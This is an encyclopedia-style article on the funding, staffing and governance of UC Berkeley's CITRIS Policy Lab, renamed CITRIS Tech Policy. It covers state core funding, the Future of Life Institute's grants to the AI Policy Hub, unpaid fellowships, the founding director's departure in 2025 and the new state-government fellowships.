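# CITRIS Policy Lab: Funding, Staffing and Organizational Structure

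## CITRIS, its core funding and the founding of the Policy Lab, 2000–2021

The CITRIS Policy Lab, renamed CITRIS Tech Policy in 2025, is a technology policy program at the University of California (UC). It began at UC Berkeley in 2018. Its researchers work on subjects such as artificial intelligence, social media platforms and data privacy, and they advise legislators and companies on them. The program is a unit of CITRIS (short for Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society), a research institute that spans four UC campuses and also carries the name Banatao Institute. The program is not a separate legal entity. CITRIS calls it an initiative and runs others on aviation, climate and health.

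The lab's position inside a state university limits what outsiders can learn about its finances. Unlike an independent American nonprofit, it does not file a public annual tax return showing its income and spending. The closest published figures are for CITRIS or, more often, for the group of four institutes to which CITRIS belongs.

### Core funding and the two-to-one match

California's legislature authorized the California Institutes for Science and Innovation in 2000. Section 92900 of the California Education Code allowed the Regents, who govern the University of California (UC), to set up four institutes through a competition run by a panel the governor chose. CITRIS, which dates its founding to 2001, has its headquarters at Berkeley and branches at Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz. The other three institutes work on quantitative biosciences, telecommunications and nanosystems. UC's central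 office lists all four on its organization chart, *Research and Innovation* (2025), and notes that their staff positions are at the campuses. Under UC rules, an ad hoc committee reviews each institute at least every five years.

An institute like this draws on core funding, grants and gifts. Core funding is recurring state and campus money that pays for basic operations whether or not any project is under way. A grant pays for a stated project over a fixed period. A gift comes from a donor or company and normally carries no contractual obligation to produce research. Grants and gifts often fail to cover the overhead of the work they pay for, such as the building, electricity and compliance staff. In its *2026-27 Budget for Current Operations*, the University of California complains that many nonfederal sponsors and donors restrict overhead payments or pay them at low rates, so the university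 has to make up the difference from other revenue. Core funding is largely meant to pay for basic costs like these before a grant arrives.

The state gave the institutes far more money for buildings than for operations. In Section 92901 of the California Education Code, the legislature stated its original intention to give UC $400 million for the institutes over the first half of the 2000s, in two streams. No more than 5% of each year's appropriation could go to operating costs, so a year with $75 million from the main stream provided at most $3.75 million to run all four institutes. The legislature left the later level of operating support to the annual budget process.

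In March 2021, the Legislative Analyst's Office (LAO), the nonpartisan office that advises the legislature on the budget, reported that the state had begun giving the four institutes a combined $4.8 million a year toward operations in 2002-03. The state later dropped the earmark and folded the money into UC's main appropriation, but UC kept allocating the same amount. Including campus funds, UC reported total core funding of $16.6 million for all four institutes. They also received federal grants, private donations and other outside money.

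According to the University of California, annual support has stayed at $16.6 million since 2013-14, with $4.8 million from the state and $11.8 million from other UC funds. The state therefore provides about 29% of the core funding. Because the amount has been fixed for more than a decade, it buys less every year, and UC calls the operating money inadequate. The unmet needs it lists include advanced equipment, technicians to run it and seed money for new research teams. Most of these are laboratory needs, and a policy program needs little equipment, though it could reasonably hope for some of the seed money.

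Neither UC nor the LAO reports how much of the $16.6 million goes to CITRIS. An equal split among the four institutes would give it $4.15 million, but there is no good reason to trust that figure, since the institutes differ in their facilities and in how many campuses they cover. UC did plan to divide equally a one-time $20 million that the governor proposed in 2021, but that money was separate and had its own purpose.

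The state has since added other one-time money. LAO's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) lists $15 million for the four institutes in the enacted 2026-27 budget, of which $9.9 million is reappropriated and $5 million is new. This one-time sum is about three times the state's regular contribution that year, but the institutes cannot prudently use it to hire permanent staff.

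Under Section 92901, at least two dollars of nonstate funds must match every dollar the state appropriates for the institutes. The recurring $4.8 million therefore requires at least $9.6 million in nonstate funds, for a combined minimum of $14.4 million.

It is not entirely clear what counts as "elsewhere." The statute lists federal and private funds but does not exclude other sources. If UC's own $11.8 million counted, the university would meet the requirement without the institutes raising any money. The LAO describes the match as coming from external and nonstate sources, which suggests that UC's money would not count and that the institutes must find the $9.6 million in grants, gifts and contracts. Even then, the requirement does not seem hard to meet. In its 2024 annual report, CITRIS credited its seed funding program alone with leading to more than $60 million in later grants, although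 that appears to be a total over many years.

The rule in Section 92901 applies to the institutes' state money as a whole and sets no target for individual programs, so the Policy Lab has never had a statutory duty to bring in two dollars for each state dollar it receives. It still faces indirect pressure to raise money. CITRIS belongs to a group of institutes with flat base funding and a legal obligation to attract outside money, so it has good reason to want program directors who can raise funds.

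CITRIS has published no separate budget or staff count for the Policy Lab. Its 2024 annual report gives totals for the whole institute, including $14.3 million in awards across 263 research projects, and mentions the lab only as one of the research initiatives. The report's leadership list, *Meet Our Team*, has three names for the health initiative, two for climate and one for the Policy Lab, its director Brandie Nonnecke. The list covers only leaders, so student assistants or shared CITRIS staff would not appear on it.

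### The founding and the director's job

Nonnecke and Camille Crittenden founded the lab in 2018 after working together at CITRIS for several years, according to a profile by Karen Vo for the University of California. Nonnecke finished a doctorate in mass communications at Pennsylvania State University in 2013, with an emphasis on telecommunications policy, and then took a postdoctoral position at Berkeley. Crittenden was deputy director of CITRIS at the time. The third member of the group was Ken Goldberg, an engineering professor who led the CITRIS Data and Democracy Initiative.

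In 2014 the three worked with the office of Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor, to develop the California Report Card, a website where Californians could grade the state government on issues such as health care policy and the cost of education. The site also recommended content to users to see whether they agreed with it. Nonnecke told Vo that they realized only later that they had been building a recommender system like those large platforms use, and that this led to an interest in how such platforms should be governed. Nonnecke and Crittenden also started CITRIS Tech for Social Good, a program that paid for student projects. An early project was a prototype of a flexible robot for disaster relief.

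The Policy Lab grew out of people and programs that CITRIS already had, but it was also part of a larger plan. CITRIS's *Announcing new directors for expanded programs*, from early 2019, presented Nonnecke and five other new directors as the result of an organization-wide strategic planning process. One of the five was Carolyn Remick, CITRIS's first director of development, who specialized in institutional fundraising. From its first months, the lab had a professional fundraiser one level above it, in addition to whatever money its own director could raise.

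Its director was supposed to bring in something. CITRIS's *Job Opportunity* notice for the position divides the working week into percentages, and on CITRIS's *Job Opportunities* page it carries the date October 8, 2018. That places it in the same autumn as the lab's launch and shortly before Nonnecke, whose postdoctoral appointment was ending, became the first director. The position was full-time and at Berkeley. CITRIS divided it as follows:

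| Share of time | Duty | Program named |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Direct and administer, with complete responsibility | Policy Lab and Tech for Social Good |
| 20% | Help develop research, attend conferences, do public relations | Policy Lab |
| 10% | Find and pursue funding and revenue | Neither by name |
| 10% | Manage money and personnel | Policy Lab and Tech for Social Good |
| 10% | Assess effectiveness and recommend changes | Neither by name |
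| 7.5% | Bring programs, departments and outside groups together | Policy Lab |
| 7.5% | Take part in budgeting and accounting | Policy Lab and Tech for Social Good |
| 5% | Serve on committees and plan for growth | Policy Lab and Tech for Social Good |

Finding funds, managing money and personnel, and budgeting make up 27.5% of the job, more than the 20% for research, conferences and publicity combined. Finding funds alone takes 10%, or half a day a week. CITRIS also required applicants to have "highly skilled fundraising experience", while it listed an advanced degree only as a preference.

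The table also shows that duties explicitly covering both the Policy Lab and Tech for Social Good take up 52.5% of the director's time. The notice doesn't divide that time between the two programs, so the lab's exact share can't be calculated, but it was less than one full-time person. The arrangement seems to have continued after the hiring, since in early 2019 CITRIS described Nonnecke as both founding director of the lab and co-director of Tech for Social Good at Berkeley and Davis.

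### Who guided the research

The notice is ambiguous about how much authority the director had. CITRIS wrote that the director "independently oversees a moderately sized academic or research program" and represents it to outside organizations. A few lines later, the notice says the director works under the direction of a principal investigator to establish the center's agenda, funding and objectives. CITRIS did not name the principal investigator, the person formally responsible for a university research project or program and its sponsors' money. Some of this may be stock language, since "moderately sized" reads like a grade in a university pay scale and the lab had barely opened. Still, as written, the director ran the lab but worked under someone else's direction on the three things that matter most for its independence.

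The CITRIS Policy Lab does not mention a principal investigator in either of its public descriptions of itself. In one, it wrote that its director guides the research agenda in consultation with two boards. In the other, on a separate website and in otherwise nearly identical wording, it wrote that its director and the deputy director of CITRIS guide the agenda together, in consultation with the same two boards.

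The difference matters because, with the deputy director as a joint guide, a senior manager of the parent institute helps choose what the lab studies. Without the deputy director, the choice looks like the lab's own. Neither text is dated, but the version with two guides mentions that CITRIS has worked "for nearly 20 years", a phrase that also appears in the 2018 job notice, so it probably comes from the lab's first year or two. The deputy director in 2018 was Crittenden, the lab's co-founder, and the joint role may have been a personal arrangement between the founders more than a rule about the office. The lab may have dropped the mention of the deputy director once Crittenden became executive director. That is a guess, but it fits the dates better than a deliberate grant of independence does, and there is no sign that one was announced.

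Both accounts broadly agree on the two boards that the director consults. The Faculty Advisory Board consists of CITRIS-affiliated professors from the four campuses, and the External Advisory Board consists of experts from academia, companies, government and nongovernmental organizations. Neither account mentions a vote, a veto or a meeting schedule, so the boards appear to be only advisory.

The CITRIS Policy Lab published a list of its eleven faculty board members. Seven were at Berkeley, two at Davis and one each at Merced and Santa Cruz. This is lopsided for a program that presents itself as a four-campus effort, although CITRIS has its headquarters at Berkeley and the director worked there. The members' fields included computing and engineering (Hany Farid, Lise Getoor and Goldberg) and law (Elizabeth Joh, Sonia Katyal and Erik Stallman). Laura Tyson, a former dean of Berkeley's business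 school, was also a member.

Several members of the lab's advisory board already had ties to CITRIS. Goldberg had worked with Nonnecke since her postdoctoral years, and the political scientist John Zysman led the institute's new research program on the future of work. Jennifer Granholm, a former governor of Michigan who taught law and public policy at Berkeley, was a senior research fellow at CITRIS. When President-elect Joe Biden nominated Granholm for Secretary of Energy, CITRIS announced it as news about a member of the lab's advisory board. The members had reputations and contacts that a young program could use, but most were not strangers who might be expected to push back hard on its plans.

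The lab described the composition of its external board by sector but left the board off the page that names everyone else, and there seems to be no public record of who sat on it. CITRIS as a whole has a separate board, whose members are named. Its *Advisory Board Members* page includes the vice chancellors for research of the four campuses and a vice president from UC's central office, but those people oversee or advise the institute, not the lab. Without names for the lab's external board, outsiders cannot check whether an employee of a company that supported the lab's research also advised on its agenda. The board may never have gone much beyond a plan.

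The same page has a longer list of twelve affiliated scholars. Some were UC professors, such as the computer scientist Felix Wu and the communication researcher Magdalena Wojcieszak, both at Davis. Others worked elsewhere. Marci Harris ran POPVOX, Sam Woolley taught journalism at the University of Texas at Austin, and Jessica Cussins Newman led an AI security program at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. The author Brian Christian was a visiting scholar, and two visitors from Mexican universities had already left. All of these people had their own jobs or careers, and being listed does not show that the lab paid them. The lab listed only its two founders under "leadership", and only Nonnecke had an operating title. The page names 28 people in total, with evidence of a paid job at the lab for only one of them.

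### Early outside support

By 2020 the lab was producing a fair amount for its size. Nonnecke published op-eds and policy briefs, and the lab put a database of federal and California AI legislation online and ran a student competition on deepfakes. Two of its projects from that year help trace its funding because the lab named an outside partner in each.

Microsoft was the larger partner. CITRIS Policy Lab's *The Future of Public Sector Work*, which appeared "with support from Microsoft", examined how schools, social services and police use new technologies, especially AI. The researchers asked whether tools such as machine-learning decision systems made public employees' work more efficient and effective, and they also asked about fairness and accountability for the people those employees serve. The report gave separate technology and policy recommendations for each of the three areas.

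Microsoft sells software and computing services to governments, so it had a commercial interest in the subject, which makes the terms of its support relevant. The lab did not publish them. It announced no amount, did not call the support a gift or a grant, and described no conditions, such as a right for the company to comment on drafts. "Support" could even mean something other than cash. The lab did acknowledge the company's role twice in its short announcement, which also expressed concern that efficiency should not outweigh equity and does not read as a sales pitch. There is no evidence that Microsoft shaped the findings, though the possibility can't be ruled out without a published agreement.

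The other project was tiny and much better documented. The lab and Taraaz, a research and advocacy organization that works on technology and human rights, offered two fellowships of $1,000 each. The call for applications, CITRIS Policy Lab's *Human Rights by Design Fellowship*, was open to master's, doctoral and law students at any UC campus until September 30, 2020. Fellows worked on projects of their choice from January to July 2021, with feedback from the program's directors. They had to finish a product, such as a white paper, a toolkit or a series of blog posts, and give a presentation at an online event. The award came to about $167 a month over six months, too little to live on in Berkeley, so the fellowship is better understood as a small prize with supervision.

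Both winners were Berkeley students, according to CITRIS Policy Lab's *Announcing the 2021 Technology and Human Rights Fellows* (2021). Brie McLemore, a doctoral student in jurisprudence and social policy, studied surveillance in "smart cities", where devices such as networked streetlights collect data on people. Ifejesu Ogunleye, a master's student in development practice, studied what AI could do for Nigeria's economy. Each later published a white paper, according to CITRIS's *Inaugural Human Rights By Design fellows publish white papers*. Their stipends totaled $2,000.

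Applicants sent their proposals to both Nonnecke and Roya Pakzad, the founder of Taraaz and an affiliated scholar of the lab. CITRIS called the two organizations co-sponsors, but neither disclosed which of them had provided the $2,000.

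## Project grants, fellowships and the Goldman School, 2022 to mid-2025

After 2021 the Policy Lab grew mainly by starting programs with other parts of UC Berkeley. By mid-2025 it had run a graduate fellowship with a cybersecurity center, an initiative on online harms with several campus schools, and a second fellowship and a video series with the Goldman School of Public Policy. Dozens of people took part, many of them without pay. These joint programs make the lab's funding harder to trace, because a grant to one of them is not necessarily income for the lab.

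### The AI Policy Hub

The AI Policy Hub was a one-year fellowship for Berkeley graduate students whose AI research was relevant to policy. When the Hub launched in March 2022, CITRIS announced that the Policy Lab would run it jointly with the AI Security Initiative and that the first students would start that fall. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC), a research center in Berkeley's School of Information, had run the initiative since 2019. Nonnecke was a co-director of the Hub.

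Three cohorts of six students went through the program between 2022 and 2025. The first had five doctoral students and one master's student, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub announces its inaugural cohort*. All six in the second were doctoral students, and CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes second cohort of graduate fellows* places five of them in electrical engineering and computer sciences. The third had three students from that department and one each from public policy, law and social welfare, so eight of the last twelve fellows came from electrical engineering and computer sciences. The Hub mostly took people who already understood the technology and trained them in policy.

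Each fellow spent the year researching a specialized topic and developing policy recommendations. Fellows received mentoring from faculty and staff, hands-on training, introductions to policymakers and a place on the program of a public symposium. Nonnecke and Jessica Newman moderated the first symposium, in April 2023. According to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, 11 Berkeley faculty members advised the fellows over the life of the program.

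The fellows were probably on the university's payroll, because CITRIS called the first cohort "graduate student researchers", which is also the title of a paid job at UC. But CITRIS did not give a salary, weekly hours or tuition terms in any of its three cohort announcements. The year before, the lab had told applicants for its much smaller human rights fellowship that they would receive $1,000.

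### Two grants from the Future of Life Institute

The Hub's known outside money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer AI and other powerful technologies away from very large-scale harm. The institute made two awards to UC Berkeley for the Hub. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists the first, for $450,000. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists the second, for $600,000, which was the fourth largest of the 16 grants in that report.

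The Hub received two separate grants, which are easy to confuse because the Future of Life Institute described the Hub in almost the same words each time and published both grant pages in 2023, one in July and one in October. The October page, *University of California at Berkeley* (2023), gives the $600,000 figure, so the July page with the same title presumably describes the earlier award. The Hub also appears in both the institute's *2022 Grants* and its *2023 Grants*, which supports this reading.

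The two awards total $1.05 million. Both figures are amounts the institute "recommended", so the actual payments could have differed. However, the institute marks its 2022 program as completed and the 2023 funds as allocated, which suggests that the money was paid.

The $450,000 is also the most likely source of funding for the launch. CITRIS credits the institute with supporting the Hub's start in 2022, and the institute lists only one award to the Hub for that year. The institute did not publish the month of the award, so CITRIS and CLTC may have covered the first few months themselves.

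Neither CLTC nor the lab has said how they divided the money. The institute made both awards to the university, and its description names the Hub's two homes but gives no share for either. CLTC may have received more than half if it employed the students and staff, or the two may have kept a single account and never divided the money.

The table shows how much the $600,000 award alone would provide per fellow, depending on how many cohorts it covered. These figures are only illustrative because the institute did not publish the grant period.

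| Cohorts covered | Fellows | Award per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | $100,000 |
| Two | 12 | $50,000 |
| Three | 18 | about $33,300 |

The three-cohort figure is the least plausible, because the first cohort had finished before October 2023 and could draw on an earlier award. Two cohorts fit the dates best. Even then, $50,000 is not what a student received, since the money may also have had to cover staff, events and overhead.

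Staff salaries can use up a grant of this size quickly. In early 2026 UC Berkeley advertised for a new director of CLTC's AI Security Initiative, with a budgeted salary of $130,000 to $170,000 (*Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)*). Half of that salary for two years would take roughly a quarter of the $600,000, before benefits. There is no evidence that the grant paid a director, but somebody had to recruit the fellows and organize the year.

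CLTC also received $300,000 in general support from the Hewlett Foundation for 12 months from May 2023 (Hewlett Foundation, *UC Berkeley*, 2023). This grant doesn't belong in any total for the Policy Lab, although CLTC could have used some of it to keep the Hub going.

No fourth cohort seems to have followed the 2024–25 group in fall 2025. In March 2026, CITRIS described the Hub in the past tense and counted three cohorts and 18 fellows. CITRIS did not give a reason. The money may have run out; the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) does not include the Hub among that year's grant highlights, though those are only a selection. Nonnecke, one of the Hub's two co-directors, also left Berkeley, which would have made it hard to renew a program that ran on a fixed-term grant.

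### The Goldman School

Nonnecke was also an associate research professor at Berkeley's Goldman School. In a speaker biography for a March 2024 conference, the CITRIS Policy Lab (2024) said that Nonnecke led the school's Tech Policy Initiative. The lab's *Tech Policy Fellowship Application* defined the initiative as a collaboration between the lab and the Goldman School. Nonnecke therefore ran the lab and also led its partnership with the school. This must have made cooperation easy, but it also meant that much of the relationship depended on one person holding both jobs.

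The lab stayed in CITRIS. *Shaping Technology Policy*, the policy chapter of CITRIS's 2024 annual report, presented the Hub, the video series and Nonnecke's career as parts of the institute's own work. It gave Nonnecke a different academic title, associate adjunct professor. Neither title shows which unit paid Nonnecke's salary, or whether CITRIS and the school shared it.

The Goldman School had things that the lab lacked, most obviously students working toward policy degrees. One of them became a Hub fellow in 2024, and another was a student researcher on the lab's online harms work. The Goldman School also offered an eight-month executive fellowship in technology policy with the School of Information, without the lab. The lab advertised the fellowship alongside its own programs in its campus guide, *UC Berkeley Tech Policy*.

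Nonnecke had a similar tie to Berkeley's law school, as a co-director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. In January 2023 the lab helped launch a project on AI and online platforms, which Nonnecke led at the center. The director's original job had already combined the lab with a student program, and each of these later posts gave the lab another partner but took more of the director's time.

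### The unpaid fellows

The Tech Policy Initiative's main product was the UC Berkeley Tech Policy Fellows program. The first fellows arrived in March 2023 for terms of six to 12 months. By 2024–25 there were 25 fellows, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab announces new cohort of tech policy fellows*, which also lists the School of Information as a partner. CITRIS grouped them into five themes: AI in public services, comparisons of policies and standards, content moderation, human rights, and diversity in AI.

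The program was for scholars and practitioners from companies, journalism, government and nonprofits. Applicants sent a proposal of up to two pages, a résumé and a writing sample. Most fellows did not live in Berkeley, and the lab told them they "should not expect to receive financial remuneration". They got a Berkeley email address, access to mentors and events, a workshop on writing policy memos or op-eds, and help submitting an opinion piece to news outlets.

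In return, the lab required fellows to join a video meeting every two weeks, attend one in-person meeting in the fall and another in the spring, and publish a research article or white paper on the lab's website. They also had to be willing to meet students, donors and the public as Berkeley fellows.

| | AI Policy Hub | Tech Policy Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Enrolled Berkeley graduate students | Scholars and practitioners, but not students |
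| Fellows in 2024–25 | 6 | 25 |
| Pay | Terms unpublished, probably a paid research job | None |
| Expected work | Policy research and a symposium talk | An article or white paper, regular meetings, two in-person events |
| Main partner | CLTC | Goldman School |
| Known outside funder | Future of Life Institute | None |

The lab paid at most six of that year's 31 fellows, and CLTC may have paid those six instead, so the total does not indicate a large research staff. The lab's costs for the other 25 were probably limited to staff time and events, so it could expand the program without a large grant.

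Unpaid fellowships tend to select people who already have an income. The lab recruited from around the world and required two in-person meetings, and its terms did not mention travel money. A fellow's salary, and perhaps the plane ticket, would often have come from an employer, which could be a technology company with a stake in the subject. Outsiders were thus in effect subsidizing research that appeared on the lab's website, though this does not make the fellows' papers unreliable.

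The fellows also helped with the lab's other programs. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor in chief of *Wired* and one of the 25 Tech Policy Fellows, gave the keynote at the Hub's last known symposium, in April 2025.

### Our Better Web and TecHype

Our Better Web, which studies online harms such as disinformation and child sexual abuse material, had more senior leadership than the lab. It started on a small scale in April 2022 and released its first projects that fall, before the midterm elections. According to CITRIS's *Our Better Web initiative launches at UC Berkeley*, the initiative's leaders included the deans of the journalism and law schools, the head of Berkeley's computing division and Janet Napolitano, a former president of the UC system. Nonnecke was the director.

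In spring 2022, two audio journalists taught a course on digital accountability to graduate students in journalism, information, law and public policy, and the students produced segments for National Public Radio. The course was listed under journalism in the catalog, so the journalism school probably offered it. The Policy Lab maintained a database of federal bills to change Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Two master's students worked as researchers.

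CITRIS Policy Lab's *Our Better Web* called the initiative independent and described its research and leaders at length, but named no donors. The initiative may have had no large donors, since most of its leaders already had Berkeley salaries and it could have run on their time and small contributions from the schools. It also offered training for executives, which universities usually charge for. Still, a program that calls itself independent while analyzing bills about technology companies should disclose who supports it. CITRIS said that many of its experts had close ties to Silicon Valley and Washington.

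The sharing was simpler for TecHype, a video and podcast series that the lab launched in September 2023. Nonnecke hosted it and interviewed guests about subjects such as deepfakes, AI safety and content moderation. CITRIS Policy Lab's *TecHype* credits the lab and the Goldman School as co-producers and names four people besides Nonnecke on the production team, but it does not give their employers or what each partner paid. CITRIS's annual report describes TecHype as a Policy Lab series and does not mention the Goldman School's part, so someone who read only that report would assume that CITRIS had paid for all of it.

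### Did funders steer the research?

The Future of Life Institute funds research and also campaigns for particular policies. Its March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development drew more than 33,000 signatures. Its spending on policy research, outreach and advocacy rose from about $2.2 million in 2023 to $5.3 million in 2024. Its American work in 2024 centered on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The governor vetoed the bill.

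The overlap is uncomfortable because the Policy Lab advises legislators in the same state. During the fight over SB 1047, TecHype released two short explainer videos about the bill. Their titles are neutral ("What's At Stake With SB-1047?"), and the institute's grants were for the Hub, not TecHype, so the videos are weak evidence of any influence. But a legislator who watched them might have wanted to know that the institute, one of the bill's main backers, was funding another program run by the same host.

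The institute also had a personal connection to Berkeley. Stanford HAI's biography *Jessica Cussins Newman* lists Newman as an AI policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute and a research fellow at CLTC at the same time. Newman later led CLTC's AI security program, which also housed the Hub. The biography is undated, so it's unclear whether the job at the institute had ended before the first award. The connection may help explain why the institute chose Berkeley. It is more a reason for disclosure than for suspicion, because the field of AI policy was small and people who knew each other often funded each other's work.

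The institute has no products to protect and does not seem to have had a commercial motive, unlike Microsoft when it supported the lab's earlier study of public services. It does have strong views about which risks matter. Most of its money comes from a large unconditional donation that the programmer Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. In 2023 it took in about $625,000 in total and spent $16.3 million, covering the difference from its endowment.

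The best evidence against steering is what the fellows studied. In the CITRIS Policy Lab's *AI Policy Hub*, the lab describes the projects of all six fellows from 2024–25:

- Syomantak Chaudhuri worked on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a system reveals about any one person, and on letting users set their own level of protection.
- Jaiden Fairoze studied cryptographic methods for verifying where AI systems come from.
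- Mengyu Han looked at how to gather reports of AI incidents as evidence for policy.
- Audrey Mitchell examined safeguards for AI in legal proceedings.
- Ezinne Nwankwo wrote guidance on data-driven tools in social services.
- Laura Pathak studied how to involve the people whom AI affects in its development and use.

None of these projects is about human extinction or a pause in AI development. Incident reports and methods for tracing AI systems could help someone worried about catastrophes, but they are just as useful against fraud and ordinary malfunctions. The projects on courts and social services have little to do with the institute's main concerns. If the institute was trying to buy support for its campaigns, it funded projects poorly suited to that aim, at least in this cohort.

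A funder can, however, shape research without choosing anyone's topic. Once the institute decided that Berkeley should train people in AI policy, 18 graduate students spent a year on that rather than, say, broadband access or antitrust. Applicants could also see who was paying and adjust their proposals. This kind of influence over the subject seems likely to me in almost any donor-funded program, and the topics above don't rule it out.

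University rules offer only partial protection because they mostly govern what a donor can demand after the money arrives. A sponsored grant could have required a work plan and reports, which a gift normally would not. The institute calls both awards grants, but foundations often use that word for money that a university books as a gift, and neither side has published an agreement.

The people who run the programs face pressure before the funding arrives. In its 2026 job advertisement, UC Berkeley wanted the director of the AI Security Initiative to set the initiative's agenda, supervise graduate researchers and spend 20% of their time raising money from major donors and foundations. That is twice the share that CITRIS set aside for fundraising in the Policy Lab director's job in 2018. A director who has to raise money can tell which proposals are likely to get funded without instructions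 from a donor.

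## New name, new director and fellowships in state government, 2025–2026

In 2025 the Policy Lab got a new name and its founding director left, probably within a few months of each other. Since then, CITRIS's announcements about the program have mostly been about courses, public events and student jobs in state government.

### The new name and Nonnecke's departure

CITRIS still used the name "Policy Lab" in a headline on March 26, 2025. By August 8 it was advertising a course from the "CITRIS Tech Policy initiative", according to its dated news list for the program. The name changed between those dates, apparently without an announcement. The list can be misleading about when the name changed, because CITRIS also files older items, including some from 2024, under the new name.

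CITRIS gave no reason for the name change. It may have been for consistency, since the new name matches those of the institute's other research initiatives, CITRIS Aviation, CITRIS Climate and CITRIS Health. The new name is also easy to confuse with the Tech Policy Initiative, the lab's earlier partnership with the Goldman School.

Nonnecke joined Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy advocacy group, as senior policy director. The group has not published a start date, but its page *Brandie Nonnecke* lists an article by Nonnecke on the White House's AI Action Plan, released on July 23, 2025. The article says the plan came out "on Wednesday", so Nonnecke wrote it within days of the release and had probably left Berkeley by then. At the end of January, CITRIS was still presenting Nonnecke as one of its own.

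The group describes Nonnecke's posts at the lab, the law school's technology center and the Goldman School as former, so her departure ended three of the program's links to the rest of the campus. Some of the work seems to have ended too. Tech Policy Press' *Brandie Nonnecke* refers to the TecHype video series in the past tense, and CITRIS has not announced a new group of unpaid Tech Policy Fellows since the 2024–25 group.

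CITRIS's old people page for the Policy Lab is still online and lists Nonnecke as director, together with the original faculty board and affiliated scholars. The page is out of date and is not a reliable source for who runs or advises the program now.

### Crittenden's two posts

The lab's current director is Camille Crittenden, who is also executive director of CITRIS itself, according to CITRIS. Crittenden previously ran a human rights center at Berkeley's law school, chaired a state working group on blockchain and held several fundraising positions, according to CITRIS's *Camille Crittenden*.

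The directorship looks like a stopgap. CITRIS's leadership list includes directors for health and climate but none for tech policy, and it gives Crittenden only the institute-wide title. The biography calls Crittenden a co-founder of the initiative but does not mention directing it. On October 5, 2026, CITRIS called for nominations for a faculty director of the initiative. CITRIS's *News* had not reported an appointment by the start of December.

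For now, Crittenden both proposes what the program should work on and helps run the institute that has to approve and support it. In the lab's early years, its director may have shared the agenda with the deputy director of CITRIS, but the two could disagree. The only executive clearly above Crittenden is the director of CITRIS, the engineering professor Alexandre Bayen. This arrangement lets Crittenden assign shared staff to a tech policy event without asking another manager, and legislators and agency heads may be more willing to meet the head of a four-campus institute.

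The drawback is that it is nobody's job to argue for tech policy alone. An executive director has to weigh it against drones, health care and climate research when money is short. Crittenden also has to protect CITRIS's relations with technology companies and state agencies, and a policy program might have good reason to criticize both. There is no sign that CITRIS has dropped or softened a project for this reason, but one person could make that decision without leaving a record.

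A faculty director could change this. Professors normally have a salary and job security from their own departments, so they depend less on the program's donors and can risk annoying people. They also teach and usually direct such programs part-time, which makes the rest of the staff more important.

### Who else works there

There may not have been any other dedicated staff for much of this period. The staff list that CITRIS had online around March 2026 includes four people with CITRIS Health in their titles and one each for aviation and climate, but nobody for tech policy. It also includes a program manager for workforce development and several people who serve the whole institute, including an events director, a communications director and a finance manager. These institute-wide staff presumably do much of the work of running a tech policy conference. CITRIS's *Organizational Chart* has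 one chart for campus leadership and one for operations staff at the Berkeley headquarters, but none for the program.

In August 2026 CITRIS began looking for a "Program Manager for Tech Policy & Workforce Development". According to CITRIS's *We're hiring*, the manager would build programs that connect research on new technology with public policy and workforce needs. The job covers two programs, much as the director's job in 2018 covered the Policy Lab and Tech for Social Good. It may be the existing workforce job with tech policy added.

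This and the call for a faculty director suggest that CITRIS is splitting Nonnecke's old job, which it had defined to include both designing and administering the program. A professor and a shared manager could divide that work, though together they might still spend less time on tech policy than one full-time employee would.

### Courses and events

The first course under the new name, Tech Policy Design, was a short one for graduate students from all four campuses. It began in October 2025 and covered technology policy and the governance of online platforms. It ended on February 3, 2026, with a day in Sacramento, where the students met policymakers and civic leaders. In July 2026, CITRIS invited applications for another graduate course, Engineering Responsible Systems and Global Technology Policy.

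UC Berkeley held its first Tech Policy Week from October 20 to 23, 2025. CITRIS, the Goldman School and the School of Information hosted the closing summit on research, public opinion and policymaking. The joint summit is the best evidence that the tie to the Goldman School survived Nonnecke's departure, although co-hosting one takes much less commitment than sharing a professor. CITRIS has not announced a second Tech Policy Week for fall 2026.

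CITRIS held smaller events that fall. It worked with CLTC, its former partner in the AI Policy Hub, to offer Berkeley researchers a guide to dealing with the federal and state governments, according to CITRIS. It invited the public to a November 4 review of the legislative session with State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Another public conversation, on AI safety and catastrophic risk, is scheduled for December 8.

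Between August 2025 and July 2026, CITRIS posted ten items on the program's news list. They covered courses, events and the state fellowship, plus one retrospective on the AI Policy Hub. None announced a new research report, though the list is not a full record of publications and the people involved may have published elsewhere. The mix still differs from the lab's output in the years when it required even its unpaid fellows to write a paper.

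### The Responsible Technology Fellows

The program's largest new commitment is probably the Responsible Technology Fellows program, which places students in the California Department of Technology and other state departments. Undergraduate and graduate students from UC Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz could apply. CITRIS posted the first call on October 16, 2025 and closed it on October 24.

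According to CITRIS's *Apply now*, the fellowship took about 10 hours a week from January to May 2026 and paid $25 an hour. Fellows worked remotely except for two meetings in Sacramento, and travel money was available. A student who worked about 20 weeks would have earned roughly $5,000 before taxes, about five times the stipend in the lab's 2021 human rights fellowship. The Tech Policy Fellows were unpaid.

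The state also largely decides what students in the new program do, so the program is closer to a government internship than to a research fellowship. The Department of Technology interviewed the candidates, and the students joined projects that state agencies already had under way, whereas the human rights fellows chose their own topics. According to CITRIS's *Shaping California's Digital Future*, the state projects involved data services, cybersecurity, responsible AI and digital identity systems. Fellows in the new program also attended workshops on subjects such as leadership and project management.

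CITRIS did not give the number of fellows in the call, its announcement that December or its account of the final showcase in May 2026, so the total cost is impossible to calculate. Ten fellows would have earned about $50,000 in total and thirty about $150,000, not counting travel and administration.

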